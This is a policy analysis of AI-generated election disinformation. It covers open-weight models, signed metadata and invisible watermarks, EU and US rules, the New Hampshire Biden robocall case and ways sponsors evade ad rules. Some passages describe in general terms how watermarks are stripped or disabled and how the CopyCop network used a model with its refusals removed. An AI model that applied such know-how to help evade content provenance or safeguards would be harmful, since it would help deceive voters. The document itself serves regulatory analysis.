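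The network has since used more synthetic video. Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for the network in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. One post with a fabricated story about Moldova's president drew at least 2.3 million views.

### How good the open models are

By late 2026 the best open-weight text models, most of them Chinese, were months behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI had estimated the average lag at about three months. Open image generators such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, from the German company Black Forest Labs, make realistic pictures with readable text. Several open voice models can imitate a speaker from a few seconds of recorded speech.

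Open models have lagged most in video. Alibaba published the weights of its Wan 2.2 video generator in July 2025 but kept the next version, launched that September, closed. The Israeli company Lightricks released the weights of LTX-2, which makes short clips with matching sound, in January 2026. Making a long, convincing speech with such tools still takes more skill and more attempts than with the best hosted services.

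The gap between open-weight models and the leading ones matters little for most political fakes. CopyCop probably used a small model from 2024 that was already far behind the leaders at the time, yet could rewrite news articles by the thousand. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who are among the researchers least worried about AI in elections, looked at 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and concluded that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. That probably understates what a cloned voice adds, since few people can imitate a president well enough to fool his voters.

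Weak models also make mistakes that researchers can use as evidence. Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which would explain why CopyCop kept publishing the model's remarks along with its articles. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses leaked prompt instructions and repeated wording to reconstruct how an influence campaign produced its text. Better open models will make fewer of these mistakes.

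### Signed metadata and invisible watermarks

Legislators and AI companies hope that labels attached when content is made will tell viewers what is synthetic. The two main labeling methods fail in different circumstances.

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded in 2021. An image generator that follows it records which tool made the picture and any later edits, adds a hash (a short code calculated from the image data), and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a public certificate. If somebody changes the picture, the hash no longer matches, and if somebody changes the record, the signature check fails.

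But anyone can delete the record. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many platforms automatically strip metadata from uploads. Viewers then can't tell from the picture that it ever had a label.

An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID slightly changes an image's pixels in ways that people can't see but a trained detector can. For text, a language model usually has several plausible next words to choose from, and SynthID uses a secret key to tilt those choices slightly. The tilt can't be detected from a single word, but over a few hundred words a detector with the key can detect that the choices match the key more often than expected by chance.

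This kind of mark generally survives a screenshot, compression or cropping. In text, it becomes harder to detect when someone paraphrases or translates the passage, and it is weak in short factual answers, where the model has few words to choose from. A determined person can often remove an image watermark too. In 2025 researchers at the University of Waterloo published a program that made more than half of the watermarks undetectable under every scheme they tested. Google disputed their result for SynthID.

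Both methods depend on the generator adding a mark, and users of an open-weight generator can turn that step off. Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights became public in 2022, came with code that added an invisible watermark, which users could disable with a small edit. VibeVoice added a spoken notice and a watermark to its recordings, but anyone with the code could change that too. Researchers at Meta have trained a generator so that its weights produce the watermark, making it harder to disable, but others have since shown that further training can remove it.

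A missing label therefore doesn't show whether a video is real. Signed metadata is more useful for genuine footage. A campaign or broadcaster can sign its own recordings, and a forger with an open-weight model cannot produce their signatures without the secret key. Signatures only help if viewers come to expect them, and most recordings of politicians, including real ones that embarrass them, are unsigned.

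### Platforms that drop the label

Even when a generator adds a label, platforms seldom show it. In October 2025 the Washington Post made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attached C2PA metadata, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not authentic, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look.

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, ran a larger test the same month. Its staff published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only 30 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent, and Google and Meta failed to label some content made with their own tools. These are small tests by journalists, and platforms can improve quickly. But much of the test content came from companies that mark their output, an advantage the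 platforms would not have against CopyCop.

Chatbots do little better when viewers ask them to check. In January 2026 NewsGuard removed the visible watermark from 20 Sora videos and asked three chatbots whether each was real. Grok failed to recognise the videos as AI-made 95 percent of the time and Gemini 78 percent. ChatGPT, which comes from the same company as Sora, failed 92.5 percent of the time.

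A better design would combine the two methods. Microsoft researchers compared 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and digital fingerprints in a February 2026 report. They favoured linking a signed record to an invisible watermark, so that someone who finds the watermark can recover a record that a platform has stripped. This would fix much of what Indicator found, but would not help with a video that never had a signed record or a watermark.

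### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI tools for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable and detectable form, as far as technically feasible. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though for evident satire or fiction the disclosure may be discreet enough not to spoil the work. AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

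Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to give generators already on the market by 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Regulators have therefore had almost no time to enforce the marking duty.

The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other requirements, but not from Article 50, so a company that releases an open generator in Europe must build in the marking. But the company cannot make users keep the mark after they download the tool, and a person who uses it for a purely personal, non-professional purpose has no duty to disclose a deepfake. A European who made attack videos in his spare time, unpaid and with no role in a campaign, could argue that the law does not apply to him at all. The Act covers CopyCop's articles on paper, because it also applies to people abroad whose AI output is used in the EU, but Dougan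 has already ignored EU sanctions.

California is trying to regulate open models through the websites that distribute them. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment to its AI Transparency Act prohibits these sites from knowingly providing a generator for download if it fails to add the disclosures the Act requires. That would make tools that don't add disclosures harder to find on large American sites, but it would not affect copies people already have or sites abroad.

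### Rules that don't depend on the tool

Most American election deepfake laws still apply to whoever makes, pays for or shares a video, as they do when the tool is foreign. A super PAC must still report what it spends on advertising. The ban on foreign spending still covers a Russian who pays for an ad urging a vote against a candidate, and a broadcaster must still record who bought the airtime.

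The developer of an open model has no account name or prompts to give investigators, but other records can be enough to identify who made a fake. State and federal investigators used telephone companies' records to trace the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire to a Texas firm, and then to the consultant, whom the Federal Communications Commission fined $6 million. He had used a hosted voice service, but the calls would have left the same phone records if he had cloned the voice with an open model at home. An anonymous video on a social network is harder to trace, because its maker may never have paid anyone.

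Open-weight models thus mainly defeat providers' bans on political uses and requirements that the tool itself add a label. An American campaign that only wants a deepfake without a notice has little need for open-weight models or foreign tools. Open-weight models matter more to someone who wants to publish at scale without an AI company noticing.

### The case for releasing weights

David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher, has argued that developers should stop releasing powerful open models until they can meet safety requirements, including reliably marking what the models produce. A company can correct mistakes in a model it hosts, but it cannot undo a harmful open release.

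Supporters of open release answer that an open model should be judged against what people could do without it. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should show the marginal risk of an open model, meaning the harm it adds beyond existing tools such as closed models, photo editors and web search. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency took a similar view that July, when it recommended monitoring open-weight models for danger rather than restricting them. CopyCop helps their case because the network was already using AI in 2024, people wrote its most successful stories, and Dougan went on using Claude as well.

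They also point to uses that a few companies would otherwise control. OpenAI's terms bar all political campaigning, so a school board candidate who wants help with a leaflet, or a cartoonist mocking a governor, depends on what a company will allow unless she can run a model herself. A campaign that runs its own model can keep its voter data on its own machines. Researchers can examine an open model's weights directly and use the model to build and test detectors without asking its developer for permission.

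Defenders of open-weight models have the stronger argument about the political fakes made so far, because so many other tools can make the same thing. Their argument is weaker on detection. OpenAI caught the Russian and Iranian campaigns because it could see how they used its service, and developers lose that ability when people run a model on their own computers. Comparing what different tools can produce doesn't account for that loss.

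## Which designs for AI election rules withstand these routes

Open-weight models can remove the AI company from the process, but somebody still has to make a fake, pay for it or distribute it to voters. An AI election rule can put its main duty on any of these people, or on the candidate who benefits. Campaign finance law has tried most of these options for money, so its record is a useful guide if AI content is enough like money.

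### How far AI content behaves like money

AI content, like money, can move to people whom a rule doesn't cover. A donor who has reached the contribution limit can still give to a super PAC. Similarly, California's labelling law applies to committees but not to Charlie Curran.

The biggest difference between campaign finance and the use of AI in elections is cost. Campaign finance law mostly regulates amounts of money, because influence used to require a lot of it. The recording that imitated President Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary cost $150, so no plausible spending limit would have stopped it.

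Spending money also leaves records. Prosecutors caught Ryan Salame's straw donations because they could read FTX's books. A person who clones a voice on a laptop can do so without telling anyone and may leave no record outside the laptop. A donor can spend a dollar only once, but anyone on X could repost Christopher Kohls's fake Kamala Harris ad.

AI content is more like money when its sponsor wants a large audience and can't count on getting one free, because the sponsor then needs a station, a platform or a telephone company, all of which keep records of their customers. Sponsors spent heavily to show their AI ads in the 2026 midterms. But the Harris video and Curran's Batman video spread without a media buyer. A rule tied to paid delivery misses fakes like these, and there is no good estimate of how many of the fakes voters see spread without being paid for.

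### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before the primary, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in what sounded like Biden's voice, telling them to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, left an unusually complete trail of evidence, which the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes.

Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. He emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, who ran it through an ElevenLabs voice generator and sent back two recordings within about 80 minutes. Kramer's father paid the $150 fee. Kramer then gave Voice Broadcasting, a calling firm, the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters and a telephone number to display. The firm placed 9,581 calls using equipment from Life Corp., a company under the same ownership, and a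 carrier called Lingo Telecom put some of them onto the phone network. The displayed number belonged to the treasurer of a super PAC that was urging people to write in Biden's name.

Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because the number was false. Investigators had Kramer's name within about two and a half weeks, which was quick for election enforcement, but the primary had been over for two weeks by then. An industry group that traces illegal calls led them to Lingo, which named Life Corp., which named Voice Broadcasting and its client.

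On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Under that law, a caller generally needs consent to ring a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice, and the message must say who is calling. This definition is much harder to get around than those in the deepfake laws because it doesn't depend on how realistic the voice is, whom it imitates, which tool made it or how close the election is. A recording of a human impressionist would also be covered, as a prerecorded voice. A sponsor could still avoid the rule by paying people to make live calls, but those cost more. In 2025 the Supreme Court decided that trial judges need not follow the FCC's reading of this law, which makes the ruling less secure, but "artificial" seems a fair description of a cloned voice.

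The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different statute, which bans displaying a false caller ID number with intent to defraud or cause harm. The agency charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total. If Kramer had displayed his own number, he would have avoided this fine, regardless of what the voice said.

Carriers are supposed to sign each call with a rating of how sure they are that the caller may use the number shown. The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million, saying the carrier had given Kramer's calls the highest rating without checking. Lingo settled three months later for $1 million. It agreed to check the identity and line of business of every customer against independent records, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

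In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary, which the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned, was a straw poll (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). His lawyers added that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. Kramer admitted arranging the calls, so the trial was mostly about what the two laws covered, and the jurors apparently agreed with him.

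The League of Women Voters and three voters who got the call also sued. Voice Broadcasting and Life Corp. settled and agreed to a plan for preventing similar calls, according to the League. Kramer didn't appear in court, and in November 2025 the judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and barred him from doing anything similar nationwide. Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025) reports that he refused to pay the voters or the FCC.

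Kramer may never have to pay the FCC. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system of fines because the fines aren't binding until the Justice Department wins a jury trial. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the department has five years from the date of the order to sue, so it can sue Kramer until the end of September 2029. The department did sue Scott Rhodes, who made abusive robocalls, within a year of his $9.9 million fine, and a court imposed the penalty.

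By the end of 2025, the only penalty anyone had agreed to pay was Lingo's $1 million. Lingo, like a broadcaster, had a business to protect, while Kramer was one man who thought he had done nothing wrong. But the carrier's duty only led to punishment after the calls were made. Lingo hadn't checked the number. If it had, other carriers might have blocked or flagged the calls.

### Six designs and one fake recording

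The table shows how each of six places to put the main duty fares against the four routes sponsors could use to get around it. "Holds" means the rule still applies to somebody, though a regulator may not find that person in time.

| Main duty | Outside sponsor | Definitional avoidance | Foreign tool | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the speaker | Holds if it covers everyone | Weak if it depends on realism or dates | Holds | Holds |
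| AI notice from the sponsor | Holds if it covers groups and volunteers | Weak if it depends on realism or allows tiny notices | Holds | Holds |
| Duty on the AI provider | Holds | Depends on how exactly it describes the banned output | Weak if the provider has no local business | Fails once people have the model |
| Duty on the distributor | Holds for paid delivery | Holds if it concerns the customer, weak if it concerns the content | Holds | Holds |
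| Liability for the candidate who benefits | Holds only for what the candidate requests or reposts | Weak, since "request" is easy to dispute | Holds | Holds |
| Disclosure of who paid | Weak unless it names the original donor | Holds if it covers all paid election messages | Holds | Holds |

Five of the six designs don't depend on the tools, which worry people most. The weaknesses are mostly in the first two columns, where campaign finance law was also weak.

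Suppose that in October 2028 a consultant uses an open model on his own laptop to clone a Senate candidate's voice and make a fake recording in which she tells her supporters that they can vote by phone this year. A new outside group pays a calling firm to play the recording to 50,000 of her supporters. One of them records the call and sends it to a friend who backs her opponent. The friend posts it on X, and the opponent reposts it.

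A ban like Minnesota's would cover the consultant and the group, but it would cover the friend and the opponent only if they knew the recording was fake or recklessly ignored the possibility. A notice law would add little, since nobody puts an AI notice on a call that is meant to pass as real. A duty on AI providers would do nothing, because no company saw the recording being made.

The carrier and the calling firm would have the group's name and payment records, and could hand them over in days. The X post would be harder to trace because nobody paid for it. Candidate liability would cover the opponent's repost, but not the calls unless he had asked for them. The recording doesn't urge a vote for or against anyone, so under the *Buckley* test, a group that isn't a political committee might not have to disclose the spending at all. A lie about how to vote would fall outside the rule because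 it isn't an endorsement.

### Bans and notices

A ban on the speaker is the riskiest of the six designs in American courts, as California found with AB 2839. Its defenders can reply that lawmakers should write a narrower ban. The Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures, and the judge who struck down AB 2839 suggested a similar law. Such a law would cover the 2028 recording and probably Kramer's. It would not cover the Texas deepfakes of James Talarico, which misrepresented a candidate's words rather than voting rules. A ban narrow enough to survive would therefore miss most of what campaigns made in 2026.

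Even the narrow ban is hard to enforce. Douglass Mackey posted images in 2016 telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A federal jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring against their right to vote, but an appeals court reversed the verdict in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. A statute that bans the lie itself, without requiring proof of a conspiracy, would avoid that problem.

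MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that in 2025 a federal judge rejected X's claim that Section 230, the federal liability shield for platforms, overrides Minnesota's broader ban. She did not decide X's First Amendment claim, which is the greater threat to the law.

Notice laws have a better chance in court, but they burden small campaigns more than large ones. In Campaigns & Elections' *The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026), Divya Sridhar points out that the rules differ by state, medium, sponsor and date, and that a notice designed for television may not fit a six-second video. A super PAC can hire a lawyer to work out how to comply, but a school board candidate who used AI to draw a picture for a leaflet probably won't, and may stop using AI instead.

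Lawmakers could address this by agreeing on one wording for the notice and exempting small spenders. The threshold would have to include the cost of delivering the fake as well as making it, or Kramer's $150 recording would be exempt. Sridhar prefers a common industry standard alongside the laws, with a purple icon that viewers can click to see who paid. That would help sponsors who want to comply, but it would not affect those who want voters to believe the fake. The experiments on labels also suggest that people who see a notice may still absorb the message.

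### A duty on the tool: Minnesota's nudification ban

The best recent test of a duty on AI providers is a Minnesota law unrelated to elections. In May 2026 the state banned companies from offering "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude. The ban passed by 197 votes to 1 across the two chambers. The penalty can reach $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) calls it the first such ban in the country.

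Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and image generator, sued over Minnesota's AI nudification ban on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. A federal judge twice refused to block it. In the second ruling he wrote that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have acted sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended the law while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports. Neither court has decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

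Minnesota's nudification law changed Grok in the two months it was in force. According to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in the state and reported moderating over 10 percent more image-editing prompts there. The company's own rules already banned nudifying real people, so the threat of a large penalty seems to have made it enforce that ban, and the state didn't have to find anyone who had made an image.

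One objection is that a provider facing such penalties will block lawful images too. According to TechSpot, xAI says the law could cover shirtless men and people in swimwear, and that 100,000 images would cost a company $50 billion. The state replied in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026) that the ban regulates conduct, namely whether a tool may have a certain feature, and that xAI isn't speaking when a customer makes a picture. It added that the law covers only images realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, which excludes parody.

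Even if the state wins, an election version of the law would be much harder to write and defend. Minnesota could define the banned output by one visible fact, an intimate body part that was not in the original photograph. No such fact distinguishes a deceptive clone of a senator's voice from a parody or from the senator's own Spanish advertisement. Minnesota could also point out that obscene images and sexual images of children have no First Amendment protection, whereas an election law would restrict political speech, which has the most.

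A duty to get the speaker's consent before cloning a voice would be easier to describe. Most of the cloning services that Consumer Reports tested barely checked for it. A real check would have stopped the magician, at least at that website. It would also stop a comedian from cloning the president's voice to mock him, though the comedian could still hire an impressionist. A law could exempt obvious parody if the provider had some way of recognising it.

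Minnesota's law also exempts services that require technical skill from the user. Someone who downloads an open model and retrains it at home therefore seems to be outside the ban, but a company that built an easy app on the same model would be covered. The exemption is sensible for nude images, because much of the harm comes from large numbers of people, including schoolchildren, using easy tools. It is less suited to elections, where a few skilled people are enough to do harm.

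### A duty on the distributor: the EU and the platforms that left

The European Union's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Advertisers must declare that an ad is political. Platforms must label it, publish who paid and how much, keep it in an archive, and limit how they use personal data to choose who sees it. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU generally may not buy such ads. These rules apply whether or not AI made the ad.

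But Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU just before the rules took effect, Google on 22 September and Meta on 6 October. Meta objected mainly to the limits on targeting, according to Who Targets Me's *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*. Here the distributors themselves avoided the rules, since a company that sells no political ads has little to label. Google also deleted seven years of European political ad records, according to AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025).

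Hungary's election in April 2026 was a good test of what happened next. In the first nine months of 2025, government agencies, the ruling Fidesz party and their allies spent 87 percent of the 4.1 billion forints (about €10.6 million) that went to political ads on Google and Meta, according to *The Houdini Ads* by Political Capital (2025), a Budapest research institute. The institute concluded that most of the ads had gone by December.

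The political ads that remained were harder to spot. In January, 14 Fidesz candidates placed 181 Facebook ads, mostly without party branding, and Meta removed 19 of them, according to SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban*. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), from the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, describes a pro-government group that ran 183 political ads after the ban and spent at least 73 million forints. A Facebook profile with an invented name and a Russian businessman's photograph ran at least 34 ads for about €5,000, and at least 6.8 million users saw them before Meta acted. That is a large number for a country of fewer than ten million people, and it may count some users more than once.

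AI videos were central to the most persistent campaigns. In *The Enforcement Gap*, Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026) traced four anonymous Facebook pages that ran 662 ads in a single constituency of about 76,000 voters. One page, Dog Adventures, bought 121 ads for five AI cartoons praising a joke party and criticising the main opposition candidate. When an ad stopped, the page almost always relaunched the same video by the next day. Meta classified all 121 ads as political but treated each as a separate case, and the page kept going for 50 days. Google removed none of the 15 ads that Political Capital reported, though they closely matched material Meta had already taken down.

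These sponsors were evading the rules, since the regulation still required them to declare what they were doing. Nobody in Hungary could punish them, because the country had no working authority to enforce the regulation during the campaign.

Observers disagree about whether the withdrawal failed. Liberties thinks political influence moved into less transparent forms, as the hydraulic claim predicts. UTS (2026) reports that journalists at the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz judged the effect positive on balance. Both can be right, because there seem to have been far fewer ads, and voters could learn less about the rest. The government's side had been buying nearly all the ads, so the withdrawal mostly hurt the government. The opposition candidate still won in the constituency that the anonymous pages targeted.

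In the Netherlands, the loss hurt Denk, a small party that mostly represents minority communities and had relied on Facebook's targeting to find its voters. A party official told Bloomberg that a level playing field had "completely disappeared" (*Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban*, 2025). The most serious argument against duties on distributors is that a platform may drop lawful speech that is expensive to handle, because it earns little from political ads compared with everything else it sells. Its moderators can also remove too much. In Hungary, Meta's own policy was to label AI videos of politicians, but it deleted two of three pages that had posted unlabelled ones and left the third alone.

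A distributor that checks its customers has to judge content much less often, and some evidence suggests that this works better than relying on judging content. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes how researchers searched the platforms' ad libraries for the names of parties and all 753 candidates in Cyprus's May 2026 election. They found at least 2,457 political ads on Meta, 887 on TikTok and 15 on Google, although all three companies say they ban political ads. Meta asked buyers whether an ad was political but didn't check whether the buyer was a candidate. One candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Google verified advertisers' identities, and the researchers credit this for its low number.

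The gap between 2,457 and 15 probably makes Google look better than it should. Liberties points out that Google removes ads from its public archive if they break its ban, so outsiders cannot count them later. Candidates may also prefer Facebook. The Hungarian ads show that a verified buyer can run a political ad if nobody looks at complaints. Still, the official list of candidates is public, and matching customers to it is much easier than deciding whether a cartoon about dogs is a campaign ad.

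Telephone carriers already work under rules of this kind, and the FCC still enforces them. In April 2026 it sought a $4.5 million fine from a carrier in Orlando for letting in foreign calls that appeared to fake banks' numbers, according to *FCC Seeks $4.5M Fine Against Fla. Provider Over Robocalls* (Cole, 2026). The FCC has little power over callers abroad, but their calls have to enter the American network through a company it regulates. Carriers cannot avoid the duty by refusing political calls, because it covers every call. A rule that made platforms verify all large advertisers would likewise stop them from avoiding regulation by dropping political ads, as Google and Meta did.

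### The candidate who benefits and the person who paid

A candidate has more to lose than anyone else in a campaign. In 2010 a British election court cancelled Labour MP Phil Woolas's victory and barred him from the House of Commons for three years because he had knowingly made false statements about his opponent in his leaflets. Minnesota similarly threatens to take away a candidate's nomination or office. A fine does not deter a super PAC that would treat it as a cost of advertising.

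If the law held candidates responsible for every fake that helped them, their opponents could make such fakes to get the candidates punished. This is plausible, because two of the Hungarian pages presented themselves as supporters of small opposition parties that denied any connection to them. Strict liability would also have punished Dean Phillips, the rival candidate Kramer was working for, although Kramer insisted the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls.

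AI election rules should limit a candidate's liability to his own conduct. He could be responsible for asking for a fake, for reposting one, and for leaving one on his account after the person it shows has complained. That would have covered Spencer Pratt's reposts if California's law covered obvious fantasy. It would not cover hinting that a fake would be welcome, and an AI rule that borrowed the FEC's standard for what counts as a request would also leave room for redboxing.

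Disclosure of who paid has the strongest support in American law, and it avoids arguments about whether a video is realistic or synthetic. It would have revealed little in the New Hampshire case, where the $150 payment for the recording came from Kramer's father. The calling firm held the useful record, and voters could not have looked it up. Disclosure would have helped more in Hungary, where nobody knows who paid for 662 ads.

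The New Hampshire case also offers a small example of the privacy objection to disclosure. Kramer got the treasurer's telephone number from her super PAC's FEC filing, and the treasurer spent that evening and the next day dealing with the confusion. Regulators could publish names without contact details. The larger objection is that donors may face reprisals. It is as strong here as for other political spending, and the usual replies are a high disclosure threshold and an exemption for people in real danger. The threshold can be fairly high because anyone who wants to reach a whole state by paid advertising will exceed it.

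### Anti-avoidance clauses and review dates

All of these rules leave unforeseen gaps, and tax law has a general remedy for that. In 2011 a group led by the barrister Graham Aaronson advised the British government to adopt a general rule against abusive tax schemes, and Parliament did so in 2013. The tax authority can cancel the benefit of a scheme that follows the letter of the law if nobody could reasonably regard the scheme as reasonable. An election law could likewise treat conduct arranged mainly to defeat a rule as a breach of that rule, which would deal with a deepfake released one day before the window opens.

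For AI and online campaigning, this has only been proposed, and only in part. The closest proposal is from Liberties, which asks the European Commission to judge platforms by whether they prepare for "the predictable migration of influence activity into alternative forms", instead of by how they treat ads that carry a political label. A platform under such a duty could not treat Dog Adventures' 121 ads as unrelated. Liberties also wants the EU's planned public archive to include ads that platforms removed or reclassified, and the Commission to consider a register of paid influencers.

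A general clause against circumvention would probably fail in the United States if it applied to speakers. People need to know in advance what they may say, and the judge in the AB 2839 case objected to that law's vagueness even though it was far more specific than such a clause. *NRSC v. FEC* also makes courts more sceptical of rules whose only purpose is to protect other rules. A clause that binds a regulated business in its dealings with customers would be more likely to survive. The SEC's pay-to-play rule already contains a narrow clause against circumvention, and courts have upheld versions of that rule.

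Other reformers would require lawmakers to review a rule on a fixed date. Sofia Ranchordás, a law professor, has argued since the 2010s for sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it, in fields where technology changes quickly. An election rule with such a clause would force legislators to examine after each cycle how campaigns had got around it. But a deadlocked legislature would let a good rule lapse, and people who benefit from the lapse would have an incentive to cause the deadlock. A compulsory review without automatic expiry avoids that risk, but legislators could ignore the review. The EU's advertising regulation takes this approach by requiring the Commission to report on it after each European Parliament election.

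Brazil's electoral court comes closer to a working version, because it revises its campaign rules before each vote. The judges can ban synthetic endorsements at party conventions, which Flávio Bolsonaro's party used, before the 2028 municipal elections. The Texas legislature let its AI notice bill die in 2025 and normally meets only in odd-numbered years, so its next chance to pass one is in January 2027.
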